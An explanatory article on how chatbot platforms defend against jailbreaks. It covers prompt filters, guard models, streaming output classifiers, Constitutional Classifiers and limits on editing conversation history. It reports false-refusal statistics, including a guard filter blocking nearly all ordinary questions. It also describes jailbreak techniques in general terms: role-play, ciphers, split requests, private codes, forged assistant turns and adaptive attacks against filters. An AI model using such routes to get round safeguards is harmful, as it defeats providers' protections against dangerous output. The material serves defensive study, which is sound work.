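# Output moderation and response-editing limits as defences against chatbot jailbreaks

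## What is a chatbot jailbreak, and where can a platform stop one?

A jailbreak is a way of getting a chatbot to produce content its provider has tried to prevent. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text they receive. The training text includes information about chemistry, computer intrusion and other subjects that providers do not want to give to anyone who asks, so they train the model to decline certain requests. They can also screen the user's prompt, check the model's response, and prevent users from editing the chatbot's earlier responses in the conversation.

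The US standards institute uses nearly the same definition. NIST (2025) classes a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, one in which the attacker is the primary user of the system, with the purpose of getting round restrictions on the model's output. Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the attacker's task as a search problem:

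x* = argmaxₓ P(M(x) = y)

Here M is the model, y is the forbidden output the attacker wants, and x* is the input that makes this output most likely. The attacker manipulates the input x, which includes much more than the user's last message.

NIST sorts manual jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit. Some set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, for instance by asking it to play a character. Others put the request in a form the model understands but its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or a less common language. Attackers can also use a second language model to write and refine prompts automatically, or spread a request over many messages that each look harmless.

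Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, although people often confuse the two, as the programmer Simon Willison complained in a March 2024 post (Willison, 2024). In a prompt injection, a third party plants hostile text in a web page or an email that the model will read while working for somebody else. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes this third party as neither the user nor the AI. The user is often the victim. Not everyone defines the term this way, however. NIST also recognises "direct" prompt injection, in which the user's own instructions override those of the application's designer, and OWASP, a software security foundation, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, as the programming site Real Python points out.

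Who the attacker is matters more to the choice of defence than whether the attack is called a jailbreak or a prompt injection. OpenAI can ask the victim of an injection to review an email before the chatbot sends it, because the victim also wants to catch the attack. A similar check wouldn't stop a jailbreak, because the user is the attacker and would confirm the request for the forbidden answer.

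### One turn of a conversation

A user's message to a chatbot first reaches the provider's servers, where a prompt filter can check it before the model answers. The filter may be a list of forbidden phrases or a guard model, a separate language model trained to label text as allowed or forbidden. More routine checks also happen at this stage. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, a request that fails input validation returns an error.

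The server then assembles the text that the model will process. This includes the system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the provider or developer, followed by the conversation history (the user's earlier messages and the chatbot's replies) and the new message. Software splits this text into tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes, each typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one request, including both input and output.

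The model now writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. In safety training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that a refusal becomes the likely continuation of a forbidden request. The model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text, with no separate mechanism for blocking requests, so a change of context can make a refusal less probable.

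Most chat products show the reply while the model is still writing it, so output moderation, a check on the text the model produces, can run during generation or after it. Anthropic runs classifiers on the stream as it goes out, and when one detects a violation, the reply ends with a code that marks a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal can arrive before any output or partway through, and that developers should then discard any partial text. Developers have to do this themselves because their software has already received that text by the time the refusal arrives.

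Finally, the reply joins the history, which the model receives as input on the next turn. When a classifier has stopped a reply, Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or to clear the history, because further requests will otherwise be refused too. Limits on response editing, in which a user changes text that the conversation attributes to the chatbot, also apply at this stage. If an app doesn't let users alter past replies, or a server uses its own copy of the reply instead of the user's, the model receives its earlier words unchanged.

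Surveys of the field mostly leave out the last step of this path. Mao and colleagues sort defences by timing into input-level, output-level and joint ones. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, adds detectors that read the model's internal states and interventions that change those states. Neither survey has a separate category for limits on response editing.

### Control of the history

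Sending the reply back as input matters because the model has no record of the conversation except the text it receives. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that each text generation request is "independent and stateless". A chat feels continuous because software resends the old messages with each request.

The model also cannot consult a separate record of what it wrote. It receives the history as text, with markers that attribute each passage to the user or the assistant. NIST traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this mixing of instructions and data in one channel, and compares it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. Anyone who controls the history therefore controls part of x in the formula above, including what appears to be the model's own earlier output.

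On a developer interface, this control is an ordinary feature. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says that developers can write earlier assistant messages themselves, and its example conversation includes a greeting that the developer made up. Developers can have harmless reasons for doing this, such as showing the model what format to answer in. A related feature is the prefill, text that the developer supplies as the start of the chatbot's next reply, which Anthropic's newer models reject.

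The provider can also store the conversation history, so that the developer sends only the new messages. OpenAI lets developers store a conversation on its servers or continue from an earlier response by citing its identifier, and it saves responses for 30 days by default. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, in which a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request. But both companies present storage as one option among several, and developers can still send a history they wrote themselves.

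An attacker can exploit the conversation history even when all of it is genuine. Hong and colleagues note that attacks spread over several turns make use of the accumulated conversation, so checking each turn separately is not enough. A prompt filter that reads only the newest message may miss such an attack because that message may be harmless on its own.

### Attack success, false refusals and thresholds

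The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of forbidden goals for which the attack obtained a harmful answer, as scored by a judge. The judge may be a person but is usually another language model. Written out for a set S of forbidden goals,

attack success rate = (1/|S|) × Σ Y(s),

where the sum runs over every goal s in S, and Y(s) is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 if not.

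Hong and colleagues argue that the result of a jailbreak test is a property of the whole configuration (the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of goals and the judge, each with its settings), not of the attack or defence alone. They tested 11 models with 20 attacks and nine defences on 100 harmful requests, using three automated judges. They found that when they changed the description of the harmful behaviour supplied to one judge, the same outputs could receive different labels.

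They also found that a model can have a low rate of harmful answers because it fails to understand the attack, which doesn't make it safe. Under the same attacks, six hosted models and five open-weight models gave newly harmful answers at similar rates, 20.4% and 21.2%. But for a further 20.3% of requests, the open-weight models answered the plain harmful request and gave no harmful answer once the attack had rewritten it, compared with 4.2% for the hosted models. Some of the rewritten requests were too hard for the model to follow.

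The opposite error is a false refusal, in which the platform blocks a harmless prompt or response. When a classifier produces a score, somebody must set the threshold above which the platform blocks the content or sends it for a further check, and this choice is a trade-off between the two errors. For example, suppose a hypothetical platform receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 9,900 are harmless and 100 each pursue a different forbidden goal. The classifier scores every message from 0 to 1, the platform blocks those above the threshold, and the model answers the rest.

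| Threshold | Harmful messages blocked | Attack success rate | Harmless messages blocked | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 of 100 | 30% | 20 of 9,900 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 90 of 100 | 10% | 198 of 9,900 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 97 of 100 | 3% | 990 of 9,900 | 10% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 stops seven more harmful messages but also blocks 792 more harmless ones. Because harmless messages are much more common, even the middle setting blocks more than twice as many harmless messages as harmful ones. A better classifier could improve both rates at once, which moving the threshold cannot do.

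Real platforms also refuse harmless requests, and Anthropic's price list gives a rough view of the problem. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for a refusal that comes before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives, such as biology. It does not charge for these refusals in cybersecurity, and it warns that benign security work can trigger that classifier. The price list does not include the false-positive rates, but the pricing suggests that false refusals are a bigger problem in cybersecurity than in biology.

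### Apps, developer interfaces and downloadable models

The defences a provider can use depend on how people reach the model. In a consumer app, the provider runs the model, the checks and the interface, and usually keeps the history on its own servers. It can use every defence described so far, and its design of the app determines whether users can alter past replies. The provider can also act outside the conversation. NIST lists logging user activity and banning abusive accounts among the possible responses.

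The provider has less control when other companies' software sends requests to the model through an API. The model and its classifiers still run on the provider's servers, and Anthropic lists its streaming refusals there as "always on". But the developer's program can supply the conversation history, and may also set generation parameters such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. NIST notes that restricting such parameters can weaken some attacks but also hinder legitimate uses. The developer may help by adding another filter and giving customers no edit button, but may also be the attacker.

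When a model's weights can be downloaded, the provider controls none of these layers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, where there is no prompt filter or output check unless they install one, and where they can rewrite the conversation history. The downloaded model keeps its safety training, but NIST describes how further training can remove its refusals. A company that hosts such a model for others can add its own checks. Attackers can also develop a jailbreak on an open model, whose internals they can inspect, and then try it on a closed one. NIST reports that some of these attacks also work on closed models.

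A defence that looks strong in one setting may therefore be absent in another, so it helps to ask what text each layer checks, when it acts and who can switch it off. A prompt filter checks only the request, a reply filter checks the answer without the request that would explain it, and an exchange classifier checks both. A layer can act before generation, during it, or after delivery, when the user may already have the text. Timing matters even more for chatbots that can operate other software because, as Hong and colleagues point out, an output check cannot undo an action the model has already taken. On a hosted service, only the provider can remove a classifier that runs on its own servers, but anyone who has downloaded the model's weights can remove every defence, including safety training. Similarly, a developer who writes the conversation history by hand is unaffected by the lack of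 an edit button in the app, which restricts only the app's users.

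## What can a prompt filter catch, and what does it miss?

The simplest prompt filters check the request against a list, and the most elaborate are language models, but all of them work only from the prompt and sometimes the earlier conversation.

### Word lists and statistical tests

Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, describe the type of filter that needs the least computation. It searches each prompt for phrases known from past attacks, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, and for suspicious patterns, such as the same command repeated many times. Each match adds to a threat score. If the score passes a threshold, the platform blocks the prompt, asks the user to clarify it, or removes part of it. The filter takes almost no time to run, but a user can evade it by replacing a listed word with a synonym.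 It may also block harmless prompts that quote a listed phrase, such as one from a student writing an essay about jailbreaks.

Matching by meaning copes better with synonyms. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The filter stores the embeddings of known jailbreaks and measures how close each new prompt comes to them, often by cosine similarity:

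cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of the embeddings u and v is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. A reworded copy of a known attack will often score high, but a new type of attack may not resemble any stored attack.

Jaiswal and colleagues tested both filters on six small open models, using 74 elaborate jailbreak prompts for each pairing of model and defence. About 42% of the prompts got past the word-and-pattern filter and succeeded against the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. That filter performed worst of the five defences tested. Embedding matching let through about 25–30% on the larger models. However, the undefended models were tested on a different, easier set of prompts, so these results don't show how many attacks each filter stopped.

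Other filters look for text that is statistically odd. Some automated attacks add a string of near-gibberish to the request, and such strings have high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model:

perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

The sum runs over the n tokens of the prompt. For example, if the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Wong, Ng and colleagues (2025) note in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* that the test can also pick out encoded text, such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. But it's little use against a jailbreak in fluent English, because the wording is not improbable.

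### Classifiers trained on examples

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to distinguish acceptable prompts from unacceptable ones. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier never receives the written policy behind the labels, so it has to infer the policy from the examples. The developer has to retrain it whenever the policy changes, but it is fast and inexpensive to run.

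Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a very small classifier of this type, with versions of 86 million and 22 million parameters (weights). Meta's developer page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* still listed it as the current version in August 2026. It labels a prompt malicious if the prompt explicitly tries to override the chatbot's earlier instructions. According to Meta's model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the label applies whether or not the prompt is harmful. A plain request for something dangerous is therefore outside its scope.

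Meta tested the classifier on a private set of prompts, separate from its training data. At a threshold that blocks 1% of harmless English prompts, the larger version caught 97.5% of attacks and the smaller one 88.7%. The original Prompt Guard caught only 21.2%, although its AUC, another common measure, was nearly as high (0.987 against 0.998). AUC is the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless prompt. A filter can have a high AUC and still give a few harmless prompts very high scores, so the threshold has to be set so high that most attacks get through.

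OpenAI's moderation model complements a filter like Prompt Guard by scoring text and images for several categories of harm. The model is free as omni-moderation-latest, and OpenAI can return scores for a prompt and its response in the same request that generates the response. OpenAI's *Moderations* also lists a version dated September 2024.

### Guard models

A guard model is itself a language model, so it can use some general knowledge to classify text. Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting its Llama 4 Scout model down to 12 billion parameters and training it to label text. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model writes out whether a prompt or response is safe and, if it is unsafe, which of 14 hazard categories it falls into.

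In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team added a third label, "controversial", for content that some platforms would allow and others would not. To find such cases, the team trained strict and loose classifiers by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples, and applied the new label where the two disagreed. A platform can treat controversial prompts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The model comes in three sizes, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

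The Qwen team compared guard models by their F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged prompts that are really unsafe) with recall R (the share of unsafe prompts that the model flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table shows average scores, from 0 to 100, across seven English prompt sets. The strict and loose rows are simple averages of the seven scores for each mode.

| Guard model | Average F1 on prompts |
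|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 75.9 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 85.8 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict mode throughout | 86.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose mode throughout | 86.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), better mode for each test | 90.0 |

The Qwen team reports only the last of these averages for its 8B model, but a real platform can't choose its mode after seeing the answers. With one mode throughout, Qwen3Guard does about as well as WildGuard, an open guard model from 2024. The better mode also changes from test to test. On the Aegis dataset, strict mode scores 91.4 and loose mode scores 76.0, while on a dataset from OpenAI, strict mode scores 68.8 and loose mode scores 81.3. The datasets apparently use different definitions of "unsafe", so part of a filter's measured error comes from differences in policy. Meta leaves competing models out of Llama Guard 4's model card for this reason.

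OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a developer's written policy along with the prompt and reasons about how the policy applies before it gives a conclusion, so the developer can revise the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI released it in October 2025 in two sizes, of roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters, and added ready-made policies for teenage users in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. The model is also too slow and expensive to run on everything, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal version reviews.

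### Advantages of blocking early

When a prompt filter blocks a request, the chatbot never writes the harmful answer, so the user can't see part of it before a later check catches it. If the chatbot can operate other software, it never takes the harmful action either.

Blocking a request also takes little computation. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 needs about 19 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on a data-centre chip, and the platform doesn't have to generate a reply. But the provider has to check every prompt, including the harmless ones, so the filter's size matters. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025), a paper mostly about the weaknesses of these filters, lists among their other advantages that providers can update them cheaply without changing the chatbot and that they detect known attack patterns at high rates.

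### Judging a response before it exists

A prompt can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on the answer it gets. Suppose a school's chatbot tutor may explain homework but must not give finished answers, and a pupil writes, "I'm stuck on question 4. Can you help?" The tutor may reply with a hint but not with the full solution. A check on the response only has to look for the solution, whereas a prompt filter has to predict which reply the tutor will give.

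More formally, let h(y) be 1 if a response y breaks the rules and 0 if it doesn't. To decide about a prompt x, the filter would need to estimate

q(x) = Σ P(y | x) h(y),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. This is the probability that the chatbot's response to x will break the rules. If the tutor gives away the solution one time in ten, then q is 0.1. Even a filter that knew this number exactly would have to either block nine useful hints for every solution it stopped, or let every solution through. More training data for the filter wouldn't help, because the prompt doesn't determine the response.

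The value of q also depends on the chatbot. One tutor may almost always give hints where another gives solutions, so the right decision about the same prompt can change when the school updates the tutor, even if the filter stays the same.

Prompt filters are designed to label a request by what the user seems to want. Qwen3Guard, for example, flags queries that raise potentially harmful topics or are meant to elicit unsafe responses. Llama Guard 4 uses the same 14 hazard categories for prompts and responses, but Meta's definitions of the categories all describe responses. To apply them to a prompt, the model has to predict the response.

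According to Meta, filtering prompts catches unsafe content earlier, but filtering responses gives the chatbot a chance to answer an unsafe prompt safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering prompts reduced safety violations more than filtering responses did, but also raised the overall refusal rate more. Meta doesn't publish figures for these tests.

The filter also has to recognise requests that nobody has listed in advance. The pupil could ask for a "worked example" that uses the numbers from question 4, or ask the tutor to correct a blank answer sheet. Training on varied examples helps. The Qwen team used more than 1.19 million samples, including pairs of safe and unsafe prompts with nearly the same wording, so that the model would not learn to treat a harmless verb like "make" as a warning sign. But the training set can't include every way of asking for something, and an attacker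 can look for the ones it leaves out.

### Split requests and smaller filters

A pupil who wants the whole solution can ask about one step at a time. A good tutor should answer each question, but together the replies make up the finished homework. A filter that checks only the newest message will miss this, so the obvious remedy is to give it the whole conversation. Qwen3Guard uses the earlier dialogue as context when it classifies the latest query. Each check then takes more compute as the conversation grows, and the filter still has to detect that a series of innocent questions adds up to a forbidden one.

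A prompt filter can also miss an attack spread across a single long message. Prompt Guard 2 can process only 512 tokens at once, so Meta advises developers to split longer prompts into segments and scan them in parallel. This works when one segment contains an obvious attack, but less well when the purpose is clear only from the segments combined, because the classifier never receives them together. Jaiswal and colleagues found that long prompts with many reasoning steps consistently got past the lightweight defences they tested.

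Even a filter that receives all the text may understand less of it than the chatbot does. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* calls the cause "resource asymmetry". A guard model has to run on less computing power than the chatbot it protects, since otherwise the provider could use the guard as the chatbot. Some prompts will therefore be too hard for the filter to interpret but not for the chatbot.

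Language is one example of this gap. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 started from a model with no multilingual training, and its AUC falls from 0.995 on English prompts to 0.942 on multilingual ones. The larger version started from a multilingual model, and its AUC falls only from 0.998 to 0.995. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, which narrows the gap further. But a chatbot can also follow ciphers, obscure allusions and long chains of instructions, and a provider that wants its filter to follow all of these too needs a larger filter. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning, which covers checks on outputs as well as prompts, has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches.

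### Agreements to use a code

Prompt filters can catch some attacks that response checks miss, because they read the request. Suppose the pupil asks the tutor to write each digit of the answer as a colour. The reply might be "green, blue, green", which looks harmless to a check that reads only the response. But the pupil had to propose the code in a prompt, and a prompt filter can block that prompt.

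Existing tools partly support this reply. Qwen3Guard has a "jailbreak" category, applied only to prompts, for explicit attempts to override the chatbot's instructions. Wong and colleagues describe filters that decode Base64 and similar formats before the prompt reaches the chatbot, which works for codes already in common use.

A private code is harder to stop. The filter has to interpret the user's proposal to use one, so the capability gap matters here too. A filter that checks only the newest message will also miss a code that the user set up several turns earlier. The platform can't block every mention of codes, because programmers often paste encoded data into chatbots and other people ask for help with puzzles. The argument is a good reason to keep a prompt filter alongside a check on the response, but it doesn't show that the filter is enough by itself.

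### Rewriting the prompt

Some defences change the prompt before the chatbot receives it, rather than deciding whether to block it. They rely on the fact that many jailbreaks depend on exact wording, while an ordinary question usually still makes sense after a small change. The software may paraphrase the prompt, or translate it into another language and back. Wong and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, report that such rewording reduces attack success by 60–80%. Another defence, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of the prompt with random character changes and combines the chatbot's answers, so the chatbot has to run several times for each message.

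Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, make a single change with a learned rule. The rule picks positions at fixed fractions of the prompt's length and inserts punctuation marks before, after or around the words there. To find a good rule, the researchers used genetic programming, a search method modelled on evolution. They started with 50 random rules, tested each on 230 training prompts, then kept the best and combined and altered them over 105 generations. The search looked for the rule R that maximises

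−Σ J(M(T(pᵢ)), gᵢ) − λ Σ (|T(pᵢ)| − |pᵢ|) / |pᵢ|

Here pᵢ is a jailbreak prompt, gᵢ its harmful goal, T(pᵢ) the prompt after rule R has changed it, and M the chatbot. J is a judge model's score for the response, from 0 for a refusal to 10 for full compliance, so the first term rewards rules that make the chatbot comply less. The second term, with λ set to 0.01, penalises rules that make the prompt much longer. The formula doesn't measure the effect on harmless prompts, which the method protects only by limiting how much punctuation it adds.

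Reš and colleagues tested the finished rule on 33 open-weight models with 22 types of attack, and on 1,120 ordinary questions from Quora. They compared it with a Llama Guard filter, with RA-LLM, which randomly drops parts of the prompt, and with Goal Prioritization, a system prompt that tells the chatbot to put safety first.

| Defence | Mean score on harmful requests (lower is safer) | Harmful requests scoring 8–10 | Mean score on ordinary questions (higher is better) |
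|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 49.8% | 8.62 |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 26.9% | 8.35 |
| RA-LLM | 5.52 | 52.7% | 8.28 |
| Goal Prioritization | 5.98 | 54.8% | 5.70 |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 6.0% | 1.10 |

AlcaTRAz nearly halved the share of responses in the most harmful band and made answers to ordinary questions only slightly less useful. Reš and colleagues also added the gain in safety to the change in usefulness, and AlcaTRAz had the best total in 73.4% of the pairings of model and attack. But this comparison is weak evidence about guard models in general. Llama Guard, as they had set it up, scored 1.10 on ordinary questions, which means that hardly any of them got a useful answer. They say that their thresholds and implementation may be the reason.

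The results for AlcaTRAz also need some caution. The same judge model guided the search and scored the final test, so the rule may score well partly because of the judge's quirks. The researchers didn't compare the learned rule with randomly inserted punctuation, so they can't say whether the learning was necessary. The ordinary questions were all short, and none involved coding. An extra quotation mark does little damage to a question about history but could break computer code.

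Reš and colleagues also don't claim that AlcaTRAz withstands an attacker who knows its rule. All the attacks in the test were fixed in advance by people who didn't know there was a defence. Because AlcaTRAz changes a given prompt in the same way every time, somebody who knows the rule can work out exactly what the chatbot will receive. Attacks that search automatically for a working prompt are the most likely to exploit this. One of them already did well without knowledge of the rule, with a median score of 8 out of 10 after the defence was applied. Reš and colleagues cite adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence, that mostly succeeded more than 95% of the time against SmoothLLM and perplexity filters.

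## How does output moderation stop a response while it is being written?

Output moderation can check the chatbot's answer instead of predicting it from the prompt. But most chat products show the answer while the model is still writing it, so the platform has to decide when to run the check.

### Checking before, during or after display

The platform can check the whole response after the model finishes it and before showing it to the user. It can also show the text as the model writes it and stop the model if a classifier flags something. Or it can show the response unchecked and delete it if a later check finds a violation.

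Suppose a chatbot writes a 600-token response at 50 tokens a second, and the last 400 tokens are forbidden. Checking the complete response takes half a second, while a streaming classifier flags the forbidden part after its first 10 tokens.

| When the platform checks | Wait before a reply of this length appears | Forbidden text the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Before display | 12.5 seconds | None |
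| During display | Almost none | 10 tokens |
| After display | Almost none | 400 tokens, for up to 8.5 seconds |

Checking the complete reply before displaying it keeps the user from seeing unchecked text, but it delays harmless replies too, and the delay grows with the length of the reply. If the platform displays the text before checking the complete reply, the user can read harmful text before the platform withdraws it. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, give these two problems as the reason to check during generation.

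A platform can also combine the first two options by holding back each sentence until the classifier has checked it. The user waits for a sentence instead of a whole reply, and never sees a flagged sentence. The user will still have seen any earlier harmful sentences that the classifier missed.

### A chatbot that deletes its answers

In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot visibly withdrew answers. Meyer (2025) reported in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* that when users asked its R1 model about the significance of Tiananmen Square, the app began to type out information about the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope". It did the same with questions about the Uyghurs, after showing several paragraphs.

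The purpose here was political censorship, and the users weren't attempting jailbreaks. But people could also read or copy weapons instructions before they disappeared if a platform retracted them in this way. Futurism's *I'm Sorry Dave* describes a screen recording in which a Reddit user captured a DeepSeek answer before the app replaced it. Retraction may still be useful when a harmful answer would upset or mislead the person who asked, since that person has no reason to save it. It is a poor defence against jailbreaks because the user wants the text and may be ready to record it.

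### Judging an unfinished response

A check during generation has to judge a response from its beginning. The previous section used q(x) for the probability that the response to a prompt x will break the rules. After the model has written t tokens, the classifier can estimate an updated version:

q(x, y₁…yₜ) = Σ P(y | x, y₁…yₜ) h(y)

The sum runs only over complete responses y that begin with the tokens y₁ to yₜ, and h(y) is again 1 if the response breaks the rules and 0 if it doesn't. If the school tutor gives away the solution one time in ten, q starts at 0.1. It falls towards 0 if the tutor opens with a hint and rises towards 1 if the tutor begins to work through the whole problem. A prompt filter has to be applied while q is still 0.1, whereas a streaming classifier can use more evidence if it stops the response later, but the user then sees more of the text.

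In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba and Wataoka (2026) train a guard model to forecast harm in this way. They estimate the risk of a partial response by having a model write continuations of it. Existing guards more often learn to find the first point at which a response becomes unsafe, which requires somebody to label that point in the training data. The forecasting guard avoids this labelling and had a slightly higher F1 score on streaming responses, 81.9 against 80.4 for a streaming version of Qwen3Guard of the same size.

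A classifier trained only on complete responses can do badly on partial ones. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier on whole responses. It passed 93% of the harmless responses in their test when it checked each one whole, but only 63% when it ran after every token. Running it after every token also wastes computation, because the classifier rereads the response so far at each check. For a response of 500 tokens, it would process 1 + 2 + … + 500 = 125,250 tokens.

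Their alternative, the Streaming Content Monitor, stores its earlier computations and processes each new token once. Li and colleagues trained it with labels for both individual tokens and whole responses. It passed 98% of harmless responses and caught 97% of harmful ones, on average after 18% of the tokens. In the 600-token example above, that would be 108 tokens. The 18% is measured from the start of the response, so it doesn't show how much of the exposed text was harmful.

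Moderation can also stop a response too early. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), human annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses. The Streaming Content Monitor and the streaming Qwen3Guard both tended to stop before that token, which *NExT-Guard* attributes to overreaction to keywords. Li and colleagues may have contributed to this by labelling every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful. An early stop could also be a correct prediction, as when a response says that something is illegal and then explains how to do it. Distinguishing overreaction from correct prediction would require testing the classifiers on harmless responses that contain the same words.

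*Run One, Get Two* (2026) measures the delay from the start of the unsafe part instead. It compares the streaming Qwen3Guard with ToRA, a check for models that people run on their own computers, on 813 unsafe responses. With false alarms limited to 5% of safe responses, the median delay was 5 tokens for ToRA and 7 for Qwen3Guard. A stricter limit of 1% exposed more text, raising the delays to 8.3 and 17 tokens. Even at the 5% limit, both classifiers missed about one unsafe response in six.

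Checking after each sentence gives the classifier more text to judge at once. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that this method caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences, averaged over five test sets, but wrongly stopped 7.4% of safe ones. At that rate, the hypothetical platform with 9,900 harmless messages a day would interrupt about 730 replies daily. The rate on ordinary messages could be lower, because test sets often include safe responses on sensitive subjects. *FreoStream* (2026) lists excessive refusal of such content and weaker performance under jailbreaks as common limitations of streaming guards.

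### How false alarms accumulate

A classifier that checks every token has many chances to stop a harmless response by mistake. If it makes n checks, each has a false alarm rate of α, and the errors are independent, the share of harmless responses it stops is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

If a classifier checks each response 500 times, with a false alarm rate of 0.01% per check, it stops about 4.9% of harmless responses (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰). With 2,000 checks, it stops about 18%. To stop only 0.1% with 500 checks, it would need a false alarm rate of about one in 500,000 per check.

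Real errors are correlated, because neighbouring checks cover almost the same text. A classifier that is wrong about one token will often be wrong about the next, so the errors fall on fewer responses than if they were independent. In the extreme case where all 500 checks on a response give the same result, only 0.01% of harmless responses are stopped. The rate per token is therefore a poor predictor of how many users will see an interrupted reply, and a developer has to measure false alarms over whole responses.

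The developer can also require more than one flag before stopping a response. Li and colleagues' monitor stops the response when the number of flagged tokens reaches a chosen number k. In the invented example, requiring two flags instead of one would reduce the share of harmless responses stopped from 4.9% to about 0.12%, though the improvement would be smaller if errors came in clusters. In Li and colleagues' test, raising k increased the share of stopped responses that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful responses caught from about 99% to 91%. A higher k also means the user sees more harmful text before the response stops. Averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens is another way to keep a single high score from ending a response.

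### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic published a complete system of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025. The company has since replaced it with one that needs less computing power, described in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, but the first version remains a useful example because Anthropic documented its design and tests in detail. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed it to stop universal jailbreaks that would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They focused on universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise would need detailed and reliable answers to many separate questions to make such a weapon.

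The system begins with a written list of rules, called a constitution, which describes harmful and harmless categories of content. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining school chemistry and listing common medicines. A language model without safety training then writes prompts for every category, along with harmful and harmless responses. Another model removes any refusals.

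Software then creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also add harmless prompts from contractors. If a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples instead of collecting and labelling them by hand.

When Sharma and colleagues left out the examples generated from the harmless categories, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks at the same limit on false refusals. This is probably because the classifiers could no longer tell harmful questions from harmless ones on similar subjects, so the researchers had to set the thresholds higher.

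Sharma and colleagues used the examples to train two classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt and the earlier conversation, while the output classifier reads only the response. Because the output classifier could miss an answer written in a private code, they also trained the input classifier to block prompts meant to set up such a code.

### Predicting the whole response from a part

The output classifier is a language model with an extra layer, called a value head, that produces a score after each token. The score is the estimated probability that the complete response will be harmful. Sharma and colleagues trained it to minimise the following loss, a number that is larger when the predictions are worse:

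L = λ · L_NTP(t₁…t_T) + Σ L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁…tₖ))

The sum runs over k from 1 to T, the number of tokens in the response. The label y is 1 if the complete response is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p is the classifier's score after the first k tokens. L_BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is −log p for a harmful response and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. For a harmful response, a score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The researchers include it, with weight λ, to keep the model from fitting the training labels too closely.

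Every part of a harmful training response is labelled "harmful", even an innocent first sentence. If many harmless responses also begin with that sentence, no single score is right for all of them. The classifier's average loss is lowest when the score equals the fraction of training responses with that opening that turn out to be harmful. The score is therefore a forecast like q above, except that it is made without the prompt.

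The platform stops a response the first time its score passes the threshold, and it can't undo this if the score later falls. The outcome therefore depends on the highest score so far, or running maximum. If the scores for three successive tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the running maximum is 0.1, then 0.7, then 0.7. A threshold of 0.6 would stop the response at the second token, even though the response would have looked harmless after the third.

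Sharma and colleagues built this rule into training by using the running maximum as the score p in the loss. A brief high score on a harmless response then adds to the loss at every later token, so the classifier learns to give high scores only when it has strong evidence. But this could make training unstable, because only the token with the highest score so far affects the correction. The researchers therefore started with the ordinary scores and gradually shifted to the running maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

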